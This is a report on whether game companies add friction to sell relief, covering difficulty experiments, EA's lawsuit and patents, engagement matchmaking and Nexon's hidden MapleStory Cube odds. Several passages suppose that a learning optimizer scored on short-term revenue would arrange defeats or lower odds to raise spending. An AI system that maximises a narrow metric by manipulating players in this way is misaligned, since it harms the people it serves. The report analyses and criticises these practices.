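If the company had used an optimizer to choose between normal and easier boards, the choice would have depended on how the optimizer was scored. An optimizer scored by how often players used extras in each round would have chosen normal boards, where the rate was 2.29%, compared with 2.04% on easier boards. One scored by total spending per player over a month would have chosen the easier boards.

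The inequality for when friction is profitable treats the lost revenue as a future loss. In this experiment, however, the harder of the two boards brought in less money even on the first day, because people stopped playing sooner. For players like these, measuring revenue over one day would have been enough to favour easier boards.

An optimizer's results depend on what its score counts as well as the period the score covers. An optimizer scored by real money per round would have found no difference between the boards. One scored only by sales of extras would have missed the additional payments at gates, which could easily happen in a company where one team is responsible for extras and another for gates. *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025) describes how game companies experiment at every stage from early prototypes to personalization after launch, so they often have to choose what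 to score.

People can make the same mistake, as the company did in believing that difficulty sells. Within a single round, harder boards do sell more extras. According to Columbia Business School's summary, Netzer calls the general view that companies must hold back free value to earn money "myopic thinking".

### The players and boards that the experiment left out

No group got harder boards, so the results don't by themselves show that harder boards would lower revenue. Revenue may be highest at some moderate difficulty, and the normal boards may have been above that point for players who were close to giving up. Easier boards would then raise revenue from those players, but harder boards might still raise revenue from others.

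The obvious candidates are the engaged players, but the experiment excluded anyone who kept playing 20 or more rounds a week. Ascarza and colleagues say that about half of the game's users are at risk of leaving at any given time, so the experiment did not test a large group of players. A revenue optimizer would be most likely to target these committed players. Ascarza and colleagues also expect that very easy boards could put off people who want a challenge.

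With the easier boards, players who had bought something before level 20 brought in more than twice as much extra revenue as the average player. But these past buyers had nearly stopped playing, so the company had a lot to gain by keeping them. Past buyers who play every day might respond quite differently.

In *Personalized Content, Engagement, and Monetization in a Mobile Puzzle Game* (2025), Helmers, Pape and colleagues use a statistical model of player behavior to study personalized difficulty. They find that the developer of a puzzle game had already set the average difficulty at the level that maximizes revenue, but that adjusting it to each player's observable characteristics could raise revenue by 71%. Most of the increase would come from the largest spenders. These results are consistent with the field experiment if the normal boards were about right on average but too hard for players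 who were losing interest. Personalization would probably also give some players harder boards than before. However, the 71% comes from a simulation, and players might react differently in practice.

### Stricter gates

An older experiment did increase friction, but at the gates, not on the boards. In *Price Discrimination and Big Data*, Pape, Helmers and colleagues (2021) studied 292,179 people who installed a puzzle game in autumn 2013. It appears to be the same game, since it has the same five lives, 70 free coins and gates every 20 levels, and Runge worked on both papers. At that time, players could also pass a gate by inviting friends on Facebook or by collecting enough of the stars awarded for clearing levels with a high score.

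The company randomly gave new players one of three versions. The standard version had its first gate at level 40. The second version added a gate at level 20. The third kept the first gate at level 40 but no longer let players pass with stars, so they had to use coins or Facebook.

| Version | Players (approx.) | Reached level 40 | Real-money payments at gates 20 and 40, per 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
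| Standard | 43,700 | 24.5% | 1.9 |
| Extra gate at level 20 | 43,200 | 23.9% | 2.6 |
| No passing with stars | 205,400 | 24.6% | 2.6 |

Both stricter versions brought in over a third more payments at these gates. The company lost few players at the extra gate, since 95% of those who reached it got through. Most used stars they already had, but the gate led many of the others to spend their free coins early, leaving them none at level 40. Removing the stars did not leave more people stuck at level 40, as 51% of those who reached the gate in that version got past it, compared with 49% in the standard one.

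Pape and colleagues also tested whether meeting a gate early made players more wary. They compared players who had passed the level 20 gate with stars against similar players who had seen no gate there. The groups went on to play about the same number of rounds, 123 and 121 on average. If players do not change their behaviour when they learn that more obstacles are coming, a company loses less by adding them.

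These results cover only the first 15 days after installation, so they could miss later losses. They also count payments at two gates, not total revenue. Still, a company that kept whichever version sold the most over two weeks would have kept a stricter one. Ascarza and colleagues describe waiting and coins as ways past a gate but do not mention stars, so the company may have kept a stricter version.

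The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. The players in 2013 were new, but those in the difficulty experiment had already lost interest. A gate also shows players a price just when they want to go on, whereas a hard board uses up lives and may end the session before they reach anything worth buying.

### A system that learned to set difficulty

People wrote the rules in both of these experiments, but at Playtika, a mobile games company, Ben Or, Kolomenkin and Shabat (2021) built a system that learned how hard to make the game for each player. *DL-DDA* describes a trial in an eight-day mini-game inside a larger game, where difficulty meant the number of points a player had to collect. About 200,000 players received targets from a neural network, a statistical model with many adjustable numbers, and about 800,000 received targets from the company's hand-written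 rules.

The researchers first sorted players into 200 groups with similar records. Within a group of *M* players, the network then tried to make the following quantity as small as possible:

variance of the *d̂*ᵢ + (α/*M*) × Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̂*ᵢ)²

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of points that player *i* collects, *d̂*ᵢ is the target that the network sets, and α is a weight, which Ben Or and colleagues set to 1. The first term keeps the targets of similar players close to one another, which they connect with fairness. The second keeps each target close to what the player can do. They also forced the network to meet a completion rate, which is the share of players who reach their target.

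Playtika's product team wanted between 8% and 10% of players to finish. The finish rate was 12.0% under the hand-written rules and 8.7% under the network. The network was also more consistent. The finish rate exceeded 16% in 49 of the 200 groups under the rules, but in only 5 groups under the network.

Ben Or and colleagues count this as a success because the network hit the target. They do not report revenue or whether players enjoyed the mini-game more, so the trial is not evidence that friction increases revenue. It does show how precisely a company can control the failure rate. The network made the mini-game harder on average than the rules had, and more than nine in ten players failed to finish, as the product team intended. A company that wanted more players to fail so that it could sell more help could use the same system and change only the target. The network's objective would still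 refer only to player experience, even though the company had chosen the target percentage for commercial reasons.

### When waiting gives an achievement its value

So far, this report has treated friction as a burden on players. In *Pay to (Not) Play*, Lundy, Raman and colleagues (2023) argue that it may also be part of what players enjoy. They consider games in which players wait for a timer or pay to skip it. Game designers usually say that they put players' happiness before revenue, yet they price skips so high that few people buy them. On average, only about 3.5% of a mobile game's players spend any money in it. Lundy, Raman and colleagues suggest that designers set high prices because players value an achievement that seems hard to get. If skips are cheap, nobody can tell who waited and who paid, so the achievement is worth less to everyone.

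In the model, *p* is the price of a skip and *v*(*p*) is what finishing the task is worth to a player when skips cost that much. Patience is a number γ between 0 and 1, by which the player discounts a reward that comes only after the wait. Waiting is therefore worth γ*v*(*p*), and buying the skip is worth *v*(*p*) − *p*. The player picks the better option and gets

max(γ*v*(*p*), *v*(*p*) − *p*).

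Lundy and colleagues use the curve *v*(*p*) = 1 − (*p* − 1)⁴, for prices between 0 and 1, as one of their illustrations. The table applies it to an invented population of 90 patient players with γ = 0.9 and 10 impatient players with γ = 0.2.

| Price of a skip | Value of finishing | Each patient player gets | Each impatient player gets | Company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.31 (waits) | 0.24 (buys) | 1 |
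| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 (waits) | 0.44 (buys) | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 (waits) | 0.20 (waits) | 0 |

Raising the price from 0.1 to 0.5 benefits everyone. Even the impatient players, who pay five times as much, are better off because what they buy is worth nearly three times as much. At 0.9, the impatient players lose out and the company sells nothing, but the average player is even better off because most players are patient. Lundy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best price for players overall is one at which nobody buys.

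The whole effect comes from the assumption that *v* rises with the price. If finishing were worth 1 regardless of the price of a skip, raising that price from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce an impatient player's payoff from 0.9 to 0.5 and would not benefit patient players. Lundy and colleagues support the assumption with earlier research on status goods, but they do not estimate *v* from players' behaviour. They also assume that *v*(0) = 0, so a task with free skips is worth nothing. This excludes any enjoyment of the game itself, which may be reasonable for a timer but is hard to believe for a puzzle. The model also simplifies by giving all players the same *v* and letting them differ only in patience.

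Their proof also relies on a demanding condition, which requires that few players would buy at any price, compared with how fast *v* is still rising at the top of its range. The curve in the example is flat at the top, so it meets the condition only if no player has a γ below 0.75. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the example can still favour high prices.

Status also depends on other players seeing it. Lundy and colleagues have in mind games such as Clash of Clans, where players join clans and see one another's progress. In the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, fewer than 10% of users had even linked the game to Facebook. For simple games whose players take little notice of prices, Lundy and colleagues drop the assumption that value keeps rising with price. They then let players leave after any unsatisfying task, and in most of their simulations lower prices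 do better because more people stay in the game.

The model concerns the price of a skip and takes the wait as given, so it does not directly justify longer waits. It gives even less support to difficulty that the software secretly adjusts for each player, because finishing a hard level can signal commitment only if other people believe that everyone faced roughly the same level.

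## Electronic Arts and the claim that matches were rigged to sell player packs

In November 2020, three customers in California sued the games company Electronic Arts (EA). They alleged that hidden software in its sports games made people's teams play worse than they should, which led people to buy more packs of virtual athletes. They withdrew the case three months later, after EA gave them technical information and let them speak to its engineers.

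The lawsuit, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), concerned the 2017 to 2021 editions of FIFA, Madden NFL and NHL, which simulate football, American football and ice hockey. Their most popular mode is Ultimate Team, in which people build a team from cards and play matches online. Each card represents a real athlete and has an overall rating out of 99 and ratings for skills such as speed and strength. New teams consist mostly of low-rated athletes. To get better ones, people can play for many hours, trade cards on a market inside the game, or buy packs with real money. A pack is a *loot box*, an in-game purchase with random contents, and packs rarely contain the best athletes.

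In this mode, a weak team is an obstacle that packs help remove. EA had an obvious interest in selling them. According to the plaintiffs, it earned nearly $1 billion from in-game purchases, including packs, in the last quarter of 2019 alone. They also cited an estimate that the teams at a professional FIFA tournament that year were worth about $27,000 on average.

### A patent on difficulty that players cannot detect

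The plaintiffs relied heavily on a patent that EA applied for in March 2016 and received two years later. The patent, *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018), describes software that learns from past players' records to predict how likely the current player is to stop playing. The software then chooses a level of difficulty and changes game variables that the inventors call knobs. A knob might control an enemy's health, the layout of a level, or a character's speed or throwing accuracy. The software may weaken a character as well as strengthen one.

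The inventors preferred changes that players would not notice. If a game displays an enemy's health as a number, for example, the software can leave the health alone and adjust a different setting. They contrasted this with racing games that slow a car down when its driver is doing well, which players often notice and may dislike enough to quit. They also said a game could switch the adjustment off during a tournament.

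The patent's stated purpose is to keep people playing longer. It mentions spending in two places, as a sign of how engaged a player is and as something a similar model could predict. The patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, cover only predictions of whether a player will stay or leave. A company could adapt the system to increase revenue, but the claims don't describe a method of making a game harder in order to sell something.

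EA continued to patent the idea. It received a closely related patent in May 2019, which Patent Arcade summarizes in *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*, and another in August 2022, after the lawsuit had ended, for Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues' *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters* (2022).

### EA's experiment in a puzzle game

EA had also tried such a system on real players. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in one of EA's mobile puzzle games, which has more than 200 levels. Four of the paper's five authors are also inventors on the 2018 patent.

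Their objective was the total number of rounds a person plays before quitting or finishing the game. Let *R*(*k*, *t*) be the number of rounds they expect from a player who is about to make attempt *t* at level *k*. The player wins with probability *w*, and the chance of quitting is *c*<sub>W</sub> after a win and *c*<sub>L</sub> after a loss. Then

*R*(*k*, *t*) = *w*(1 − *c*<sub>W</sub>) *R*(*k*+1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*<sub>L</sub>) *R*(*k*, *t*+1) + 1.

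The first term covers players who win and go on to the next level, the second covers players who lose and try again, and the 1 counts the current round. The software works backwards from the end of the game to find the best *w* for every attempt. It then picks a starting layout with about that win rate from 100 random ones. On one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest layout and only 15% with the hardest. The goal of the level stays the same, so players do not see that anything has changed.

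Because the formula is linear in *w*, the best choice is always the easiest or the hardest board available. Suppose 3% of players quit after a win and 8% after a loss, and those who stay would play 50 more rounds starting from the next level or 48 starting from another attempt at this one. A win then leads to an average of 0.97 × 50 = 48.5 future rounds and a loss to 0.92 × 48 = 44.2, so the software picks the easiest board. On the last level, it picks the hardest board, because a win leaves no more rounds to play while a player who loses may try again.

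An optimizer can therefore learn to create obstacles just to prolong play, even if nothing is for sale. Xue and colleagues counted rounds partly to keep the software from rushing players to the end by making the game too easy. They do not report how often it made boards harder than usual. But the formula shows why a hard board is not enough to establish a friction-then-sell strategy, even in a game that sells relief.

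The experiment began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. A control group got layouts at random, while EA gradually increased the share of players with adjusted boards.

| Phase | Share of players with adjusted boards | Increase in rounds played | Increase in playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10% | 4.4% to 4.5% | 4.4% to 4.8% |
| Second month | 40% | 7.0% to 7.9% | 7.9% to 9.0% |
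| Next four months | 70% | 6.3% to 7.2% | 7.3% to 8.0% |

The ranges reflect differences between iPhone and Android players. Xue and colleagues also compared revenue, because the goals of increasing revenue and increasing engagement might conflict. They found no statistically significant difference in revenue. They attribute this to the software mostly retaining players who were about to leave, who are less likely to spend.

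That may be right, but they give no revenue figures, so a modest rise or fall could have gone undetected. If players had spent as much per round as before, revenue would have risen by roughly 4% to 8%, along with the number of rounds. First-day purchases did rise roughly in proportion to rounds in the experiment that Ascarza and colleagues analysed. Neither experiment supports the idea that secretly making a game harder increases sales, and neither involved a sports game.

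### The theory of harm

The plaintiffs, Jason Zajonc, Danyael Williams and Pranko Lozano, wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had bought the games since November 2016. They argued that all these buyers had overpaid. EA advertised its games as authentic simulations, and a simulation is worth less if software influences who wins.

They also argued that interfering with matches leads people to buy more packs. If the software interferes, an athlete rated 90 may sometimes perform like a lower-rated one, so the owner concludes that the team is not good enough and buys more packs in the hope of finding better athletes. The software can make those athletes underperform too, so the cycle continues.

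This would be a friction-then-sell strategy if the software weakened teams because doing so sold packs. But the complaint also contains a different account, in which adjusting the difficulty keeps people interested and people who play more spend more, without anyone's team having to seem inadequate. Proof that EA adjusted matches to keep people playing would have supported the argument about authenticity but would not have shown that EA created obstacles to sell packs.

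Another problem with the theory about packs is that when people play each other, the software cannot make everybody lose more often, because weakening one team helps the other. A puzzle game, by contrast, can give everyone a harder board. To increase sales, the software would have to steer losses towards people who respond by buying packs and away from those who would give up. The plaintiffs did not describe such targeting. Their theory also requires people to keep believing in high ratings after highly rated athletes have let them down, when some might decide that packs are a waste of money.

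The complaint contains no measurements from matches. The plaintiffs quoted the patent and made allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things they believed but did not know first-hand. Only Lozano said he had bought packs. The plaintiffs treated EA's public denial that it used such software as part of the concealment. They said they would be unable to find out whether future editions used it, since part of its function was to stay hidden.

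### How the case ended

The plaintiffs dropped the case in February 2021. In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, a statement on its website, EA said the technical information and conversations with its engineers had confirmed that Ultimate Team contained no dynamic difficulty adjustment or "scripting", the players' term for rigged matches. EA acknowledged owning the patent but said the technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be". GamesIndustry.biz reported in *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* that EA still faced two other class actions, one each in the United States and Canada. Those cases concerned whether loot boxes broke gambling laws, a question that does not depend on hidden difficulty.

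The withdrawal is good evidence in EA's favour. The plaintiffs were claiming on behalf of millions of customers and would have had good reason to continue if the engineers' answers had helped them. But no court ruled on the allegation, and the explanation for the withdrawal comes from EA. In its statement, EA did not include the technical information or specify which editions the plaintiffs asked about and whether they saw source code or records of live matches. An auditor could have had much deeper access than a conversation with engineers would give.

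Before the withdrawal, an outsider could have made a plausible case against EA. The company earned a great deal from packs, and it had built software that changed difficulty without players noticing, tested it on real customers and patented it. These facts made the allegation worth investigating, but EA apparently did not use the software in Ultimate Team. Only people inside the company could supply the information that ended the dispute.

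Outsiders could still have done more than the plaintiffs did. Ultimate Team gives every athlete a visible speed rating, so volunteers could have timed the same athletes' sprints over hundreds of matches. Slower sprints after an athlete's owner had won several games in a row would be evidence of adjustment. Repeating the test in a mode where packs are no help would provide a rough sale-off comparison. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the software might be adjusting something the volunteers hadn't measured, such as passing accuracy.

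### Patents at other companies

Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, had faced similar suspicions three years earlier. In October 2017 it received a patent on matchmaking, the process by which a game decides who plays with whom. *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017) quotes two of the patent's examples. In one, the software matches a novice with a highly skilled sniper so that the novice will want to buy the sniper's rifle. In the other, it puts a player who has just bought a weapon into a match where that weapon is especially effective, so that the player feels the purchase was a good one and may make another.

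If the sniper is an opponent, the novice's defeats are friction that the rifle relieves. In the second example, the software makes the purchase look good instead of undermining it, which is the reverse of what the plaintiffs later alleged against EA. This approach seems the more natural way to encourage repeat purchases, but it could still be manipulation on the trickery account, because the buyer forms a false belief about how good the weapon is.

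Activision told Gwaltney that a research team independent of its game studios had filed the patent in 2015 as an exploratory idea, and that no game used it. GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions* also reported a denial from Bungie, the studio that made Destiny. Nobody outside these companies appears to have checked these statements, so the public has less evidence than in EA's case, where people with an interest in proving the company wrong were at least able to question it.

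In *Unfair play?*, King, Delfabbro and colleagues (2019) looked at such patents more systematically. They searched Google Patents for documents containing both "game" and "microtransaction" (a small purchase inside a game), and found 429. After they removed those about payment technology and those that closely resembled others, 13 remained. The table describes six of them.

| Company | Information used | What the software decides |
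|---|---|---|
| Activision | Players' experience and the items they use | Whom to match with whom |
| Activision | Player's profile and behaviour | Which promotional messages to send, and when |
| NetEase | Payments and behaviour in the game | Which non-paying players resemble payers, and what price to offer them |
| Kabam | Experience, progress and past spending | Which items a player can buy, and at what price |
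| Kabam | Purchase history | The odds of getting each item from a mystery box |
| Kabam | None mentioned in the summary | How much waiting time a purchase removes, partly by chance |

Most of these systems adjust features of the offer, such as its price, timing or odds. Activision's matchmaking comes closest to creating an obstacle, because it changes what happens to a person during play. Kabam's patent covers selling reductions in waiting time, and the buyer may not know in advance how large the reduction will be. King and colleagues do not describe the patented system as lengthening the original wait.

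A study of 13 game patents argues that patents have advantages over watching a game in action, because a patent sets out how a system works and what its developers intended. But it cautions that these patents show what some companies could do and do not represent games in general. Nine of the 13 belonged to one company, Kabam. EA's difficulty patent, which later became the basis of a lawsuit, was not among the 13.

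King and colleagues add that companies often choose not to patent their methods, to avoid disclosing them. Companies may also patent methods they never use, as EA and Activision say they did for the games in question. Patents can therefore mislead about which methods are in use, and a regulator who looked only for patents would tend to investigate the companies that had disclosed the most.

### Choosing opponents instead of changing the match

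EA's denial covers software that automatically adjusts the difficulty of play. It is less clear whether it covers matchmaking, which can make a match harder without changing how any athlete performs. EA's researchers had also studied matchmaking. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing opponents to keep as many people playing as possible, whereas most games pair people of similar skill.

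The paper used data on 36.9 million one-on-one matches from an unnamed EA game. It was probably a football game, because about a fifth of the matches ended in draws and the data include goal differences. After three losses in a row, 5.1% of players stopped playing for at least a week, about twice the share who stopped after two losses and then a win. A system designed to keep people playing therefore has a reason to match someone on a losing streak with a weaker opponent, who then becomes more likely to lose.

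The software estimates how likely each player would be to leave after every possible pairing, then picks the set of pairings with the fewest expected departures. In simulations with pools of 200 to 500 players, it retained on average about 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. In the smallest pool, of 100 players, it did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a company could optimize for another measure instead, such as spending. They report no trial on live players, but Wang, Liu and colleagues have since used reinforcement learning to match players for engagement and deployed the system in two games (*EnMatch*, 2024).

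An optimizer built to maximize spending might learn to arrange defeats for people who tend to buy packs after losing. It could do this even if every athlete performed exactly as rated, so timing sprints would not detect it. There is no evidence that EA has done this. To find out, an investigator would need to know how EA chooses opponents and what it optimizes in choosing them.

Selling advantages in competitive games can also have benefits. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, models a game with two skill levels in which people leave only after a losing streak. In this model, selling competitive advantages ("pay-to-win") can increase engagement when most people are low-skilled, because purchases change the mix of skill among the people available to play. In *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could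 Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release about the paper, INFORMS cautions that pay-to-win is not beneficial everywhere.

The paper also includes a case study of 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess, in which better matchmaking increased engagement by 4% to 6%. That result concerns the choice of opponents, so it does not test the finding about pay-to-win. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of whether players are better off, since they may keep playing a game they regret spending money on.

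The argument for pay-to-win depends on buyers getting a real advantage. A pack with a better athlete improves the buyer's team and changes the mix of skill. But if software then held the athlete back, as the plaintiffs alleged, the buyer would have paid without getting a stronger team, and the benefit in the model would disappear.

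## Hidden changes to loot box odds in MapleStory

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which could read the company's internal documents, found that Nexon had secretly lowered the odds of getting what buyers most wanted from a paid item in MapleStory, Nexon's online role-playing game. In January 2024 it fined Nexon 11.642 billion won, about $8.9 million. Nexon has asked a court to cancel the fine. EA's customers never produced similar evidence that EA had weakened the athletes it sold.

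### What a Cube did

MapleStory, released in 2003, is a free-to-play game in which players fight monsters and try to strengthen their weapons and armour. A piece of equipment can carry three bonuses, such as extra damage to boss monsters or a better chance that monsters drop items. In May 2010, Nexon introduced the Cube, an item that replaces these bonuses with new ones drawn at random. Players paid about 2,000 won (roughly $1.50) per Cube, according to KED Global's *Nexon fined over MapleStory in-game item selling* (2024).

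One Cube seldom produced what a player wanted, and a bad draw could leave the equipment weaker, so players bought another. In the KFTC's view, Nexon exploited players' wish to strengthen their characters quickly. The Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine* reports that Cubes came to account for 30% of MapleStory's sales. The game also had other random upgrades. In *Learnings From The Case of Maple Refugees*, Park, Denoo and colleagues (2023) put the cost of completing one of these for all 25 pieces of a character's equipment at well over $20,000.

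Weak equipment is the friction in MapleStory, and Cubes relieve it. Lowering the odds does not weaken equipment, but it makes each Cube less effective, so players need more of them. The plaintiffs in the EA case alleged much the same about packs.

### What the commission found

At launch, every bonus was equally likely. From September 2010 Nexon made the popular ones appear less often, and from August 2011 to March 2021 it made some of the most wanted results impossible. KED Global describes these as options that did not appear at all. In a March 2021 notice, translated in Orange Mushroom's fan blog post *Restoring Customers' Trust, Cube Probability and Logic, & Further Compensation* (2021), Nexon gave a narrower explanation, that certain bonuses could not fill all three places. For example, extra boss damage could appear at most twice on the same item, and an increase to all skill levels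 only once.

Nexon did not tell players about either change. In August 2011 it announced that nothing about Cubes had changed. *Nexon faces hefty fines for alleged deceptive practices on in-game items* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that, according to the KFTC, Nexon published hundreds of other notices about its games between 2010 and 2021 without mentioning the odds. Internally, staff described the new odds as something players could "discover through adventure". They also had instructions not to answer complaints quickly, because customers would only write again sooner. The KFTC found a similar hidden change in another Nexon game, Bubble Fighter. It had already fined the company in 2018 for giving false information about random items in Sudden Attack, another of its games.

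In the March 2021 notice, Nexon said that when it added a new top tier of bonuses, it limited the combinations to stop players from becoming too strong against bosses. This is plausible, since designers might want such a limit even if Cubes were free. Balance could also be a reason to make popular bonuses rarer, but it does not explain why Nexon announced that nothing had changed.

The evidence of concealment is therefore strong. The evidence that Nexon created an obstacle to sell its removal is more circumstantial, because none of the messages the KFTC quoted shows anyone lowering the odds to sell more Cubes. The KFTC did not need to prove that motive, because it relied on a law against deceptive methods in online selling and on the fact that Nexon sold about 550 billion won of Cubes between September 2010 and March 2021 without telling buyers what had changed.

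An investigator could try to test Nexon's motive with a sale-off comparison, checking whether popular bonuses became easier to get after Nexon stopped selling Cubes. A column by the law firm Daeryun Law recounts that Nexon ended those sales after the fine, and Orange Mushroom's *MapleStory Live January 9 2024 Cubes and Meso Changes* (2024) describes how it began charging for resets in the game's own currency. The result would be hard to interpret because Nexon was also trying to win back players' trust.

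### How lower odds raise spending

Suppose each Cube has a probability *p* of giving the result a player wants, and the player keeps buying until it comes. Let *N* be the average number of Cubes needed. The player always buys one, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the player is back at the start, so

*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*.

At odds of 2%, the player needs 50 Cubes on average and spends 100,000 won. If the company halves the odds to 1%, the averages double to 100 Cubes and 200,000 won, even though the price of a Cube stays the same. The number of Cubes a player needs also varies widely with luck. At 1%, about one player in ten will need more than 230 Cubes and spend more than 460,000 won.

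Most players eventually give up. If a player stops after 100 failures, the average number of Cubes used is (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰)/*p*. The odds below are invented, but the price is real.

| Odds per Cube | Average spending, never giving up | Average spending, stopping at 100 Cubes | Share who succeed within 100 Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100,000 won | 87,000 won | 87% |
| 1% | 200,000 won | 127,000 won | 63% |
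| 0% | no end | 200,000 won | 0% |

With the limit, halving the odds raises spending by about 46% instead of doubling it. The most profitable odds are zero, because every player then spends the whole budget. This works only while players believe that Cubes can produce the result they want, so a company that wants to profit from very low odds has a strong reason to hide them.

The table assumes that players choose their limit without regard to their luck and that failure doesn't reduce their later spending. In reality, some would stop sooner, and others would quit the game and spend nothing more. But an optimizer that controlled the odds and counted only a few weeks of sales could easily move towards the bottom row. In MapleStory, people set the odds, and nothing in the KFTC's published findings suggests that a learning system was involved.

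### How the changes came to light

The dispute began in February 2021 with the patch notes for a game update. They concerned a system, separate from the Cubes, that added random bonuses to equipment. Nexon then admitted that an error had made strength bonuses appear more often than others, which put characters who relied on other abilities at a disadvantage. Because the pandemic prevented large gatherings, players hired trucks to display protest messages. They also campaigned for a law on odds. Park and colleagues report unverified estimates that up to 400,000 players left the game.

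On 5 March, under this pressure, Nexon published the odds for Cubes and the rules about combinations. It did so because of a scandal about something else. Customers had not proved anything about Cubes from their own results. The KFTC opened its investigation the same month.

A single player could hardly have worked out the hidden changes to the odds. Suppose a bonus has a 10% chance of appearing in each of the three places. If the places are independent, it fills all three once in every 1,000 Cubes on average. Someone who bought 1,000 Cubes for 2 million won would still have a 37% chance of never seeing that combination, so a player who never saw it could reasonably blame bad luck even if it was impossible.

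Players could detect more by pooling their results. Park and colleagues describe years of shared experiments in which MapleStory players spent real money to work out which bonuses in the other system were hardest to get. Assuming a price of about 2,000 won each, Nexon sold something like 275 million Cubes. If a combination had odds of one in a thousand, thousands of players would have received it, so its complete absence would suggest that it was unavailable. Even then, players would have learned only that the combination was missing, not whether Nexon had removed it or why.

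The reduction in September 2010 would have been even harder to find. The original odds lasted about four months, so comparing them with later odds required records from that summer. By 2021, even Nexon's records may not have gone back far. When it compensated players for the faulty system outside the Cubes, it could cover only the previous two years because it had deleted older logs. Nexon also checked the Cube odds using logs from the second half of 2020 and reported that they had not changed outside an announced event. That may well be true, but six months of data could not reveal a change made ten years earlier.

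In the same notices, the game's director apologized that the team did not fully understand content developed in the past. So a company can lose track of a rule even when people wrote it. The KFTC could still read old documents and messages, and in court it has relied on some that describe a need to conceal the change.

### Refunds and the fight over the fine

A player who had spent 11 million won on items in MapleStory sued Nexon. In November 2024, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld an order for Nexon to return 5% of the money, or 550,000 won. According to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court rules against Nexon in suit over deceptive practices*, this was the court's first ruling on suspected manipulation of odds by a Korean games company.

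The Korea Consumer Agency organized a collective mediation that stood to benefit many more players. Nexon agreed to compensate all affected users, not only those who had applied. The total was about 21.9 billion won, according to the official announcement, which the blogger walk around (2024) reposted in *Nexon Collective Dispute Mediation Reaches Record Compensation Amount*.

The fine amounts to about 2% of the Cube sales that the KFTC counted, and the mediation payment to another 4%. If the hidden changes raised Cube sales by more than about 6.5%, Nexon would have gained more than it paid, before counting legal costs and the players it lost in 2021. It is unclear how much the changes raised sales. The size of the penalties suggests that a company expecting only a small chance of discovery would have had little financial reason to avoid such changes.

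Nexon's challenge to the fine depends on what counted as deception before March 2024, when the law began requiring companies to publish odds. At the final pleadings in April 2026, Nexon argued that the KFTC was applying the new rule to old conduct, that silence is an omission and not a deceptive act, and that there was no evidence that consumers had been misled. The KFTC replied that hiding a change for the worse was already illegal under consumer law, regardless of the rules on publishing odds. The Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Claims "Retroactive Regulation" vs. KFTC Asserts "Consumer Deception"* sets out both positions.

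Nexon also argued that the KFTC was inconsistent in treating secrecy about the new odds as deceptive when it did not object to secrecy about the original ones. The argument has some force for the September 2010 reduction, since players who never knew the odds could not have been relying on a particular figure. It is much weaker for the combinations, because people kept paying for results they had no reason to think impossible, and in August 2011 Nexon told them something false instead of staying silent.

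At a hearing in March 2026, a judge asked the KFTC why it needed to argue that Nexon had lured customers, when it could argue that Nexon had used deceptive methods to sell to them. The KFTC answered that it had stressed luring because Nexon denied it, as Inven Global's *Nexon's MapleStory Appeals Fine as Seoul High Court Resumes Hearing in April* reports.

On 22 July 2026, the day it was due to rule, the Seoul High Court postponed its judgment for the third time, to 2 September. NewsTomato's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기* (2026) quotes Lee Cheol-woo, a lawyer who worked on the Supreme Court case, as expecting the judges to reconsider the amount of the fine rather than cancel it entirely. Another expert thought they might accept the argument about applying the law retroactively. The court did not rule in September either. It reopened the case and set a further hearing for 28 October, according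 to 정's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로* (2026).

### The refunds of January 2026

Nexon responded much faster when players found faults in MapleStory: Idle RPG, a spin-off launched on 6 November 2025 in which characters mostly fight by themselves. By examining its animation frame by frame, players found that increases in attack speed between 66.76% and 99.99% had no effect, though many had paid to make their characters stronger. Another fault had made the highest results impossible to get for weeks when players paid to redraw a character's abilities. Players learned of this only after Nexon had quietly corrected it, according to GosuGamers' *Nexon apologises for MapleStory probability error, announces full refund for players*.

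On 28 January 2026 Nexon apologized for making a correction without telling anyone and offered to refund every purchase since the launch. It had never done this for a game before, according to Sports Kyunghyang's *Nexon offers 'full refunds of all post-launch payments' amid probability controversy* (2026). A players' association then withdrew its complaint to the KFTC.

Nexon calls the faults errors, and there is no evidence that anyone intended them, but an accidental zero probability harms buyers as much as a deliberate one. The attack speed fault was easier for players to find. Attack speed behaves the same way every time, so one careful person with a video recording can expose a false promise about it. A result missing from a random draw is harder to notice because its absence looks like bad luck.

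### Spending on loot boxes and problem gambling

Hidden odds do more harm if the people who keep buying are those least able to stop. In *Video Game Loot Boxes Are Linked to Problem Gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers about their spending and about signs of problem gambling, such as betting more than they could afford. The severity of problem gambling accounted for about 5% of the variation in spending on loot boxes (η² = 0.054), but only 0.4% for other in-game purchases. The difference suggests that the random element contributes to the link, and not just a general tendency to overspend.

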